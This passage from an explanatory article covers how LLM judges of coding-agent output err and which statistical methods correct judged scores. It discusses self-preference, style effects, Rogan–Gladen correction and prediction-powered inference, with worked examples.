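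A judge's errors can lead a developer to choose the worse agent, even when the confidence interval excludes a tie. Li also studied τ-bench, in which agents handle simulated customer-service conversations and a program checks whether the database ends in the right state. In the retail conversations, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but GPT-6 Sol, acting as the judge, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 24.1.

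The cause was Claude's habit of calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy prohibited. Claude did this in every conversation, about seven times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o did it much less. The database check did not test for this, but the judge's prompt required agents to follow the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in about a third of them. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successes. GPT-6 Sol may have been right to object under the written policy, but its scores were misleading because the evaluator was using them to estimate success on the database check.

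### Do judges favour their own code?

There is only weak evidence that judges strongly favour their own code or code from models by the same company. Crupi and colleagues broke down each judge's errors by the model that wrote the code. GPT-4-turbo's acceptance rate for Java was 41 points too high for its own functions and 19 to 35 points too high for other models' functions. The difference was statistically significant, but its effect size was negligible by the team's measure, and the other four reliable judges showed no preference for their own code. The comparison also doesn't hold the test result fixed, so it mixes favouritism with differences in how often the models fail.

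A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming to separate this deserved preference from the harmful kind, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer. The harmful kind occurred mainly on tasks that the judge was bad at solving. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful preference.

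A judge's uncertainty can also look like favouritism. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes choose the wrong one, whether it or another model wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how the judge behaves when neither answer is its own. In reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 90% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant.

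Li's results for judges and agents from the same family were also mixed. On the customer-service tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was lenient towards Claude's failures and GPT-6 Sol was lenient towards GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, was harder on GPT-4o. On the web-browsing tasks, a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 8 points less often than other agents' failures. A judge from a different company is a sensible precaution, but it would not have removed the main pattern in Li's data, because judges from both OpenAI and Google favoured strong models in general.

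### An audit that uses only failed patches

Faros AI, a company that sells evaluations of coding models, found model-dependent error in its own judge with a simpler method. Faros' *The effort halo* (2026) describes a judge that scores each patch from 0 to 1 against a list of requirements written for that task by another model. The judge doesn't see which model wrote the patch. The audit has four steps:

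1. Run the tests on every model's patches and keep only the patches that passed none of them.
2. Have the judge score these patches.
3. Group the scores by the model, or by the surrounding program (the harness), that produced the patches.
4. Compare the groups' average scores with one another and with the models' solve rates.

Every patch in the audit failed completely, so success on the tests cannot explain large differences between the averages. The method needs no statistical model, and Faros reports that it took about ten minutes per benchmark.

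Faros first looked at all the failed patches from seven models on 217 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified. The judge's average scores for these patches ranged from 0.68 for Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 to 0.87 for Gemini Flash 3, which is high for code that doesn't work. Faros reports that known-correct patches averaged 0.80 in an earlier validation on SWE-bench data, although the tasks may not be comparable.

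Some of this spread is justified, since a patch that passes most of the tests is better than one that passes none. But differences remained when Faros kept only the patches that had passed no tests. The highest average, 0.86, went to a model that solved 16% of the tasks, while a model that solved 33% scored lower. Faros repeated the audit on SWE-bench Verified with patches from 15 combinations of models and harnesses, and the averages for patches that passed no tests differed by up to 0.35.

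Faros then compared patches from the same model in different harnesses. These averages cover all failed patches:

| Model | Agentless | Tools | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | – | 0.40 |

Changing the harness moved the average by 0.21 for both models. Faros says this holds the model's capability constant, which is only partly true. A harness determines which files a model sees and whether it can try out its changes, so it also affects how close a failed patch comes to working. A comparison of four current systems with solve rates between 58% and 68% is more persuasive. Their averages differed by 0.10 on patches that passed no tests. The system with the highest average solved 60% of the tasks, and the one with the lowest solved 66%.

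### What Faros changed in the patches

Faros tried to find which feature of the code led the judge to give extra credit. Models with unexpectedly high scores also wrote more logging statements (a correlation of 0.71 across models), more error handling (0.54) and more comments (0.50). A correlation over so few models is weak evidence, so Faros edited failed patches and had the judge score them again.

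Adding neutral comments changed the average score by −0.009. Adding comments that claimed the patch was correct and complete changed it by +0.003, and removing the model's own comments changed it by −0.006. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero.

Adding logging and error handling lowered the scores. Faros had a model insert about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments into each of 149 failed Python patches, and checked that the faulty logic stayed the same. Their average score fell by 0.05. Average scores fell by 0.07 for JavaScript and TypeScript and by 0.03 for Go, mostly because the judge marked the patches down for doing more than the task required. Also, only about 3% of the original failed patches contained logging and about 10% contained error handling, which is too few to explain a difference across nearly all patches.

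After ruling out these features, Faros concludes that the judge responds to the code's overall style, such as how a model divides up the logic and which abstractions it chooses. Faros inferred this by elimination; no experiment changed a patch's overall style while keeping its behaviour the same. Differences in how close the patches came to working could also explain part of the result. A patch can pass no tests and still be nearly right, especially if the task has only one or two tests.

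Faulty tests are another possible explanation. OpenAI no longer recommends SWE-bench Pro. Faros's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken* reports that OpenAI estimates about 30% of the tasks are faulty, mostly because the tests require more than the task description does. Some of the patches that Faros's judge scored highly had failed such tests. If some models fail overly strict tests more often than others, the audit would count good patches as evidence of bias. The results on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks were screened, are less exposed to this problem but not free of it.

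Faros and Li both found that judges generally give higher average scores to failed work from stronger models. In an earlier validation of Faros's judge, the rank correlation between a model's solve rate and its average score on failed patches was 0.94. Faros considers most of this effect deserved credit for near misses and counts only the rest as bias, but all of it is error when the scores are used to estimate solve rates. Faros now treats small score gaps as ties and uses results from tasks that have tests to adjust close comparisons.

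### Changing how code looks but not what it does

Controlled experiments avoid the question of near misses because the researcher changes the code's appearance but not its behaviour. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect human-written solutions to beginner-level programming contest problems, with 200 problems in each of five languages. They removed the original comments, made six kinds of change to each program, and had judges assess the versions. The judges are old, but the results show how sensitive a judge can be to such changes.

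The table gives GPT-4o's acceptance rates for Python. The last column shows the judged rate for a model that solves half of its tasks, calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| Change to the code | Accepts correct | Accepts incorrect | Youden's J | Judged rate at a 50% solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 0.48 | 61% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 0.43 | 71% |
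| Variable names replaced by 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% | 0.43 | 66% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 84.6% | 39.2% | 0.45 | 62% |
| An unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 0.45 | 55% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% | 0.51 | 54% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 17.5% | 0.43 | 39% |

The judge's ability to separate right from wrong, as measured by J, hardly changed, but the share of programs it judged correct ranged from 39% to 71%, even though the programs behaved identically. A judge could therefore discriminate well overall and still give two equally good models very different scores if one habitually labelled its code as correct.

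Other judges were also sensitive to these changes. The "correct code" comment raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 19% to 35%. A single unused function had no consistent effect across judges and languages, but adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 37% to 53%. Having Gemini write test cases before its verdict roughly halved the average effect of the changes on incorrect programs, but lowered its accuracy on the unchanged programs from 72% to 67%.

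These changes exaggerate what models do. Few models name variables with random letters, so the experiments show that appearance can affect a judge's verdict, but not how much it does in an ordinary comparison.

Faros's results also conflict with Moon's, because comments vouching for the code made no difference to Faros's judge. Faros scored longer patches against a list of specific requirements, while Moon's judges gave a single verdict on a short program. Either difference, or the choice of judge, could explain the conflict. Evaluators can find out how a particular judge responds by repeating the edits on a sample of their own data.

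Crupi and colleagues made subtler edits, such as turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or swapping two independent statements, to the same 332 functions in which they had planted bugs. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. The edits may not have caused all of these rejections. The team used only functions that both judges had accepted, so if a judge's verdict on the same code varied between runs, the change could appear only as a new rejection.

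Text around the code can have a similar effect. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) had judges choose the better of two candidates and changed only the prompt. Cues that favoured one candidate made judges choose it more often, whether or not it was the better one. Distracting material lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between sets of software tests from 77% to 63%. Such cues make a judge's errors depend on the model when they differ between models, for example if the prompt reveals which model wrote each candidate.

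It is unclear how far current judges share these weaknesses. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what short programs do when they run, which a judge also has to do. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% on the original programs to 76% on versions with renamed variables, and to about the same level on versions rewritten without changing their meaning. Gemini 3 Pro did equally well on the originals, but its accuracy fell much less. GPT-5.2 may have seen the original programs in training, which would exaggerate the drop, but the result suggests that even a strong model can depend on familiar-looking code.

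## How can measured error rates correct a judged score?

The judged rate depends on the solve rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false acceptance rate. Once an evaluator has measured the two error rates on a calibration set, the solve rate is the only unknown, and rearranging the identity gives it:

**solve rate = (judged rate − false acceptance rate) / J**

For model A, this gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.60, the true solve rate. Subtracting 0.30 removes the acceptance rate that a model with no correct outputs would get, and dividing by J undoes the shrinkage.

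Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to work out how common a disease is. A screening test misses some ill people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results is a bad estimate of the share who are ill. For a judge of code, an acceptance corresponds to a positive result, and a correct output corresponds to an ill person.

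A medical example shows how large the correction and its uncertainty can be. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study found that the test had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, less than half the raw figure, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the specificity, which the validation study measured on only 32 uninfected women.

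### The margin of error

The corrected solve rate depends on three measured numbers, each with its own chance error. Lee and colleagues use a formula that combines them into a variance, the square of the standard error:

**variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²**

Here p is the judged rate over n tasks, and θ is the corrected solve rate. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ incorrect calibration outputs, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ correct ones. The formula assumes that the calibration outputs are a separate sample from the judged tasks. According to Edwards and colleagues, the formula already appeared in the 1978 paper.

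The first term is the sampling error of the judged rate. The second is the error from the estimated specificity, weighted by (1 − θ)² because a mistake about specificity matters only for the incorrect outputs. The third is the error from the estimated sensitivity, which matters only for the correct outputs. Dividing by J² is necessary because the correction multiplies errors in the judged rate, as well as real differences, by 1/J.

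Suppose the judge assesses 1,000 of model A's outputs, and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs.

| Source of error | Calculation | Result | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged tasks | 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000 | 0.000224 | 25% |
| Estimated specificity | 0.40² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 100 | 0.000336 | 38% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 0.60² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 | 0.000324 | 37% |
| Total | | 0.000884 | 100% |

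Dividing the total by 0.36, the square of J, gives 0.00246. The standard error is the square root of this, 5.0 points, so the 95% margin is 9.7 points. The correction moves the estimate from 66% to 60% and widens the margin from 2.9 to 9.7 points.

The wider interval is the correct one for uncertainty about the solve rate, since the narrow one describes only the judge's acceptance rate. If an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, the wider interval would contain the true solve rate of 60% about 95% of the time, compared with only about 2% for the narrow one.

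The extra width also reflects the evaluator's uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the judge had happened to accept 35 of the 100 incorrect calibration outputs instead of 30, the corrected estimate would have been 56%. The evaluator could not have told from the 1,000 judged tasks that the calibration sample was unlucky.

Judging more tasks therefore reduces the margin only a little. With 10,000 judged tasks and the same calibration set, it falls from 9.7 points to 8.5. Enlarging the calibration set to 1,000 outputs of each kind, while keeping 1,000 judged tasks, lowers it to 5.6. Even if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, the margin would be 4.9 points, because the judge's mistakes would still make right and wrong outputs harder to tell apart.

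For small samples, the simple interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side can be unreliable. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use Lang and Reiczigel's 2014 version, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration group, makes a similar adjustment to the judged tasks and shifts the interval's centre slightly. For model A, the adjusted interval runs from 50% to 70%, almost the same as the simple one. The adjustment matters more when a calibration group has only ten or twenty outputs, or when the judge made no errors in a group, because the simple formula would then treat the judge's error rate there as known to be zero.

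### Dividing the calibration set

An evaluator who can afford 200 calibration outputs has to choose how many should be correct. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the split that minimises the variance:

**correct : incorrect = θ√(q₁(1 − q₁)) : (1 − θ)√(q₀(1 − q₀))**

More labels should go to the kind of output that is more common in the evaluation, and to the kind on which the judge's verdicts vary more. For model A, the share of outputs times the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts is 0.180 for one kind and 0.183 for the other, so an even split is almost ideal. For a model that solves only 20% of its tasks, the best split with the same judge is 28 correct and 172 incorrect outputs. With 1,000 judged tasks, this split lowers the margin of error to 11.1 points, from 13.2 with an even split.

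The rule uses the solve rate and error rates, which the evaluator is still trying to find. Lee and colleagues get around this with a small pilot of, say, ten outputs of each kind. They then use an approximate rule based on the pilot's error rates and the judged rate:

**incorrect / correct = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))**

The approximation works best when the judge is accurate. For the model that solves 20%, it would give 59 correct and 141 incorrect outputs if the pilot estimates were accurate. This split isn't ideal, but its margin of 11.6 points is well below the 13.2 points of an even split. Ten outputs of each kind give only a rough idea of the error rates, so the pilot is better for choosing a split than for deciding whether to trust the judge.

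When people supply the labels, they must check each output to learn whether it is correct. Finding 172 incorrect outputs may therefore require paying for many more labels than budgeted, and Choi and colleagues leave this screening cost out of their calculation.

Executable tests make the screening easy. The evaluator runs all the available outputs, sorts them by test result and sends a random sample from each group to the judge. To collect 172 failures from a model that solves 20% of its tasks, the evaluator would need about 215 outputs. Failures are harder to collect from strong models. If a model solves 95% of its tasks, the evaluator would need about 2,000 outputs to get 100 failures.

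The evaluator can choose how many outputs to take from each group, but should pick them at random within the group. For instance, using only failures that crash immediately would make the judge's specificity look higher than it is.

### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same error rates as the one in this example. They gave it 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, tried 21 solve rates from 0% to 100%, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true solve rate, except near the solve rate where the judge's two types of error cancel. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every solve rate. The simulation gave the judge the same error rates on both sets of outputs, so it confirms the statistics but doesn't show that a real judge's error rates would match across the two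 sets.

They also used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These votes served as the labels, but they record preferences and can't establish correctness the way a test can. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, they estimated win rates for six early models, including GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes for calibration. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

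The corrected scores were less reliable for ranking. The table shows how often each method put all six models in the same order as the human votes did.

| Judge | Votes used for calibration | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models correctly in most splits, and the correction made the ranking worse by adding noise from a small calibration set. The gap between the closest two models was about six points, much smaller than the width of the intervals. The correction helped when 40% of the votes were used for calibration. An evaluator who needs only a ranking should check whether the calibration set is large enough for the correction to remove more error than it adds.

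### When the labels alone are better

An evaluator can also estimate the pass rate from a labelled sample alone, without a judge. If an evaluator ran the tests on a random sample of 200 of model A's outputs, the share that passed would have a margin of error of 6.8 points. The judged estimate in this example is less precise, with a margin of 9.7 points from 1,000 judged tasks and a calibration set of 200.

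Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge has the smaller variance. They assumed that the calibration outputs are a random sample and that judging is so cheap that the number of judged tasks is unlimited. For large samples, the corrected judge wins when:

**θ(1 − θ) × J² > (1 − θ) × q₀(1 − q₀) + θ × q₁(1 − q₁)**

The left side grows with the judge's ability to separate right from wrong, and the right side grows with the uncertainty about its error rates. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge helps at some solve rates only if both exceed about 85%. At 90% each, it helps for solve rates between 17% and 83%. By the same condition, a judge with a J below 0.5 can never help. The example judge has a J of 0.6, but its specificity is too low for it to help at any solve rate.

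Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, so whether a judge meets the condition also depends on the task.

Choi and colleagues found the same with exact answer keys in place of votes. They had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Even with the ideal split and no charge for screening, using the judge saved labels in only six pairs. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, reaching the same precision without the judge would have taken 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking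 the answers directly. No pair saved labels on MMMU-Pro, a similar set of questions with images. Paying for the judge's verdicts reduces any saving further.

The best judges of short code do much better. At the error rates Mahmud measured for Claude Haiku 5.5 on hardware designs, estimating a 60% solve rate would take about a ninth as many test results with the judge as without it, if judging is free and unlimited. This saving is uncertain because the error rates come from a small sample. The judges in Li's study of software patches can't meet the condition because their median J values are below 0.4.

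All these comparisons assume that the evaluator could label a random sample of the tasks of interest. People can often do that for a fee, but executable tests are harder to extend to new tasks. The company with 5,000 untested customer requests could use the tests alone only on its 300 tested tasks, where the solve rate may be very different. The corrected judge uses outputs from the requests, but its margin of error may be wide, and its accuracy depends on whether the judge errs at the same rates on the requests as on the tested tasks.

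### The assumption behind the correction

The correction is valid if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in calibration and in use. The share of correct outputs may differ, since neither rate depends on it, so an evaluator can calibrate on 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs and apply the measured rates to a model that solves 60% or 20% of its tasks.

Other ways of using the calibration set don't have this property. For example, 82% of the outputs the judge accepts from model A are correct, compared with 43% for a model that solves 20%. Applying the 82% to the weaker model would badly overstate its solve rate.

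Lee and colleagues showed the difference in a simulation. They fixed the solve rate at 50% in the evaluation and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout. The alternatives they compared became biased when the two solve rates differed. One of these was prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judged score by the average gap between verdicts and labels.

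If the error rates do change, the size of the resulting mistake is known. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias that remains however much data the evaluator collects. In the terms used here, it is:

**bias = [ θ × change in sensitivity + (1 − θ) × change in false acceptance rate ] / J**

Here θ is the true solve rate, each change is the rate in use minus the rate in calibration, and J is the calibration value. Suppose the judge accepted 30% of model A's incorrect outputs in calibration but accepts 40% in use. The corrected estimate would be 6.7 points too high (0.40 × 0.10 / 0.60). The margin of error would not reveal this, because the variance formula assumes that the error rates are the same in use as in calibration.

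The tolerance for a different share of correct outputs is less useful than it sounds, because the judge's error rates often differ too. A model may solve fewer of the untested tasks because they are harder, and its mistakes on hard tasks may be harder to spot. Li's judges, for instance, accepted failed patches much more often on issues that no other model had solved than on issues that all the other models had solved. A calibration set of easy tasks would therefore tend to understate false acceptance on hard ones, making the corrected solve rate too high.

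Lee and colleagues suggest calibrating separately for groups of outputs whose error rates may differ, such as short and long ones. The evaluator corrects the judged rate in each group and averages the results, weighted by each group's share of the evaluation. This relaxes the assumption, since the error rates need to match only within each group. But each group has a smaller calibration set, which makes its estimates noisier, and the method can't correct for differences the evaluator didn't measure.

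### When J is close to zero

The correction divides by J, so the standard error grows in proportion to 1/J as J falls. The earlier judge with a J of 0.2 accepts 70% of correct outputs and 50% of incorrect ones. With that judge, model A's 1,000 judged tasks and 200 evenly split calibration outputs would give a margin of 37 points. The evaluator would learn only that A solves between 23% and 97% of its tasks.

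When J is zero, the formula divides by zero and no correction is possible. When J is just above zero, small random errors in the calibration set can produce absurd results. For example, if this judge's measured sensitivity were 60% and its measured false acceptance rate 58%, a judged rate of 62% would give a corrected solve rate of 200%.

Better judges can also produce impossible results. If the example judge, with its 30% false acceptance rate, accepted only 25% of a model's outputs, the corrected solve rate would be −8%. Lee and colleagues set such values to 0% or 100%, but the evaluator should still find out why they occurred. A value slightly outside that range may be due to chance, but Edwards and colleagues point out that an impossible result can also mean that the measured error rates don't apply to the new data.

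A real judge's J can be close to zero. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge the answers that Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, gave to MMLU-Pro's biology questions. J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the calibration data couldn't show that the verdicts contained any information about correctness. The corrected intervals for Gemma's accuracy covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

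*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports a similar problem on newer Chatbot Arena votes, where two judges compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and the calibration sets had only 40 to 50 votes. The Rogan–Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide, even at 90% confidence. Methods that rely less on the judge when it is weak gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide from the same data.

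With a very weak judge, the raw score may be closer to the truth than the corrected one. Fiedler cites a 2003 study of disease screening by Greiner, which found that the correction can increase the average squared error. The judge with a J of 0.2 would give model A a raw score of 62%, only two points too high, while the corrected estimate would typically be off by nearly 20 points. But the raw score is close only by coincidence, since the same judge would give 52% to a model that solved 10%.

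Fiedler advises evaluators to publish sensitivity, specificity and J with their intervals, and to make weaker claims when J is low. Evaluators can estimate all three from the calibration set, so they can find out that a judge is unsuitable before using it at scale.

### Testing whether a model meets a standard

Some decisions require only a yes or no, such as whether a model fails on fewer than half its tasks. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test for such questions. It presumes that the model fails too often and certifies it only if the judge's verdicts are strong evidence against that. Their paper counts a failure as the "positive" result. In the terms used here, the procedure has four steps:

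1. Measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set.
2. Convert the limit on failures into a limit on rejections. If a model failed exactly half its tasks, the example judge would reject 70% of its incorrect outputs and 10% of its correct ones, or 40% overall.
3. Lower that limit to allow for chance error in both the judged tasks and the calibration set. With 1,000 judged tasks and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the combined standard error is 3.1 points. To keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model at about 5%, the evaluator subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which gives a cut-off of 34.8%.
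4. Certify the model if the judge rejects a smaller share of its outputs than the cut-off.

The judge rejects 34.0% of model A's outputs, just under the cut-off, so A passes. An evaluator who took the judge's rejection rate as the model's failure rate would set the cut-off at 47.4% instead. That cut-off would almost always certify a model that fails 55% of its tasks, because the judge would reject only 43% of that model's outputs.

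Feng and colleagues' theorem allows the risk to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow, although they describe the 5% limit as guaranteed for finite samples. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small, and suggest exact methods for those cases.

They tried the test on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers, with human labels as the truth and Llama models among the judges. It generally kept the rate of wrongful certification near 5%. It certified more of the models that deserved it than a test using the labels alone when the judges were accurate, and fewer when they were poor. When a model's failure rate is close to the limit, the test beats the labels alone under the same condition that Lee and colleagues found for estimates. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually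 certified even more of the deserving models.

A method that used the judge's exact error rates would have outperformed all of these. Feng and colleagues call the difference the "oracle gap", and a larger calibration set narrows it. Where executable tests supply the labels, enlarging the set may require little more than extra computing and judging.

They also warn against choosing a judge and measuring its error rates on the same data. If an evaluator tries ten prompts on one calibration set and keeps the best, that prompt's measured error rates will probably be too low, because it did best partly by luck. The evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of tested tasks and measure its error rates on another.

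## When is it better to correct by the average gap between judge and tests?

Correcting by the average gap is usually better when an evaluator can run tests on a random sample of the tasks of interest. It requires no assumption about the judge's errors, and its tuned version gives a narrower interval than error-rate correction with the same tests. If the tested tasks are not a random sample, for example because only the easier ones have tests, the corrected score can be badly wrong.

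### How the correction works

Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference (PPI). The evaluator averages the judge's scores over many tasks, then adds the average difference between the test result and the judge's score on a smaller tested sample:

**solve rate = average judge score on the judged tasks + average of (test result − judge score) on the tested tasks**

A pass or an acceptance counts as 1, and a failure or a rejection counts as 0. The difference for each output is its test result minus the judge's verdict. Model B from the earlier example solves 60% of its tasks. The judge accepts 90% of its correct outputs and 40% of its incorrect ones, so its judged rate is 70%. In a typical tested sample, 16% of the outputs are wrong acceptances, each with a difference of −1, and 6% are wrong rejections, each with a difference of +1. The average difference is therefore −10 points,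 and adding it to the judged rate gives an estimate of 60%.

Apart from chance, the judge's average score is the same on the tested sample as on the other tasks. The formula adds one of these averages and subtracts the other, so on average they cancel and leave only the pass rate. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method therefore stays valid even when the predictions are poor. It still works if the judge is more lenient on hard tasks or, as with B, towards a particular model, because the evaluator measures the gap on that model's own outputs.

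### Correcting rubric scores

The same PPI formula works for a judge that scores outputs from 0 to 1. The model's offset is the average difference between the test result and the judge's score. Error-rate correction would first need a threshold to turn the scores into verdicts.

Suppose the judge gives model C an average score of 0.74 over 1,000 tasks. On 200 tested tasks, C averages 0.75 but passes 62%, so its offset is −13 points and its corrected solve rate is 61%. Model D averages 0.70 and has an offset of −8 points, so its corrected solve rate is 62%. The correction removes C's four-point lead, but it doesn't show that D is better, because an offset measured on 200 tasks can easily be wrong by several points.

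The evaluator has to measure the offset for each model separately, because it differs between models even if a judge has the same error rates for all of them. Model A's judge overstates the solve rate by 6 points for A, but would overstate it by 22 points for a model that solves 20% of its tasks.

### Why a weak judge needs a smaller weight

PPI adds the judge's chance errors to those of the tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives the variance for accept-or-reject verdicts, which in the terms used here is:

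**variance = p(1 − p)/n + [share of wrong verdicts − (p − θ)²]/m**

Here p is the judged rate, θ the solve rate, n the number of judged tasks and m the number of separate tested tasks. With 1,000 judged and 200 tested tasks, the variance of model B's estimate is 0.21/1,000 + (0.22 − 0.01)/200 = 0.00126, so the 95% margin of error is 7.0 points. The 200 tests alone would give a margin of 6.8 points, so adding the 1,000 verdicts makes the estimate slightly less precise.

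Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

**solve rate = pass rate on the tested tasks + λ × (average judge score on the judged tasks − average judge score on the tested tasks)**

A weight λ of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The expression in brackets shows whether the tested sample was unusually easy or hard according to the judge, and λ sets how much to adjust the pass rate for that.

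The best weight depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the test results. For accept-or-reject verdicts, it is the difference between the share of accepted outputs that are correct and the share of rejected outputs that are correct, multiplied by n/(n + m). For B, 77% of accepted outputs and 20% of rejected outputs are correct. The difference is 0.57, and multiplying it by 1,000/1,200 gives a weight of 0.48.

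Suppose that 116 of the 200 tested outputs pass (58%). The judge accepts 134 of the 200 (67%), compared with 70% on the other 1,000 tasks, so the tested sample seems to have been slightly hard. Untuned PPI adds the full three-point gap to the pass rate and gives 61%. But a three-point drop in this judge's acceptance rate typically goes with only a 1.7-point drop in the solve rate, so the full adjustment is too large. PPI++ adds 1.4 points and gives 59.4%.

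Tuning lowers B's margin to 5.9 points, about what 260 tests would give without a judge. In large samples, the tuned estimate is at least as precise as the tests alone, because the judge's weight falls towards zero when the judge is uninformative.

The table below gives margins of error, in points, for a model that solves 60% of its tasks. Every method uses the same 200 randomly chosen tested tasks, and all but the first also use 1,000 judged tasks. The first row uses the error rates that Mahmud measured for Claude Haiku 5.5 on hardware designs.

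| Judge accepts correct / incorrect outputs | Tests alone | PPI | PPI++ | Error-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 3.5% | 6.8 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 90% / 30% (model A) | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| 90% / 40% (model B) | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| 70% / 50% | 6.8 | 9.1 | 6.7 | 36.2 |

The choice of correction hardly matters when the judge is excellent. With the weakest judge, untuned PPI is clearly worse than using the tests alone, and PPI++ is only slightly better than using the tests alone.

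A single weight may not be enough for graded scores. If nearly all outputs scored below 0.9 fail and most of those above it pass, the relationship between score and pass rate is far from a straight line. An evaluator can instead estimate the pass rate in each band of scores. *Efficient Inference* tested this in a simulation with three rating levels. All the corrected intervals contained the true average about as often as they should. When the relationship was not a straight line, estimating the average outcome separately for each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++, which did slightly better than PPI.

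### Comparison with error-rate correction

For model B, error-rate correction gives a margin of error of 12.1 points, about the same as 63 tests would give without a judge, even though the evaluator has run 200. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the tested sample only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the share of tested outputs that passed, which is a good estimate of the solve rate when the sample is random.

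*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than error-rate correction for any imperfect judge with a positive J, and that PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. An evaluator can model the judge's error rates and recover the lost precision by using maximum likelihood, which finds the solve rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the data, including the pass rate of the tested sample. In large samples, this method is exactly as precise as PPI++.

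The paper's simulations used 2,000 outputs, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had labels. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of untuned PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the error-rate intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

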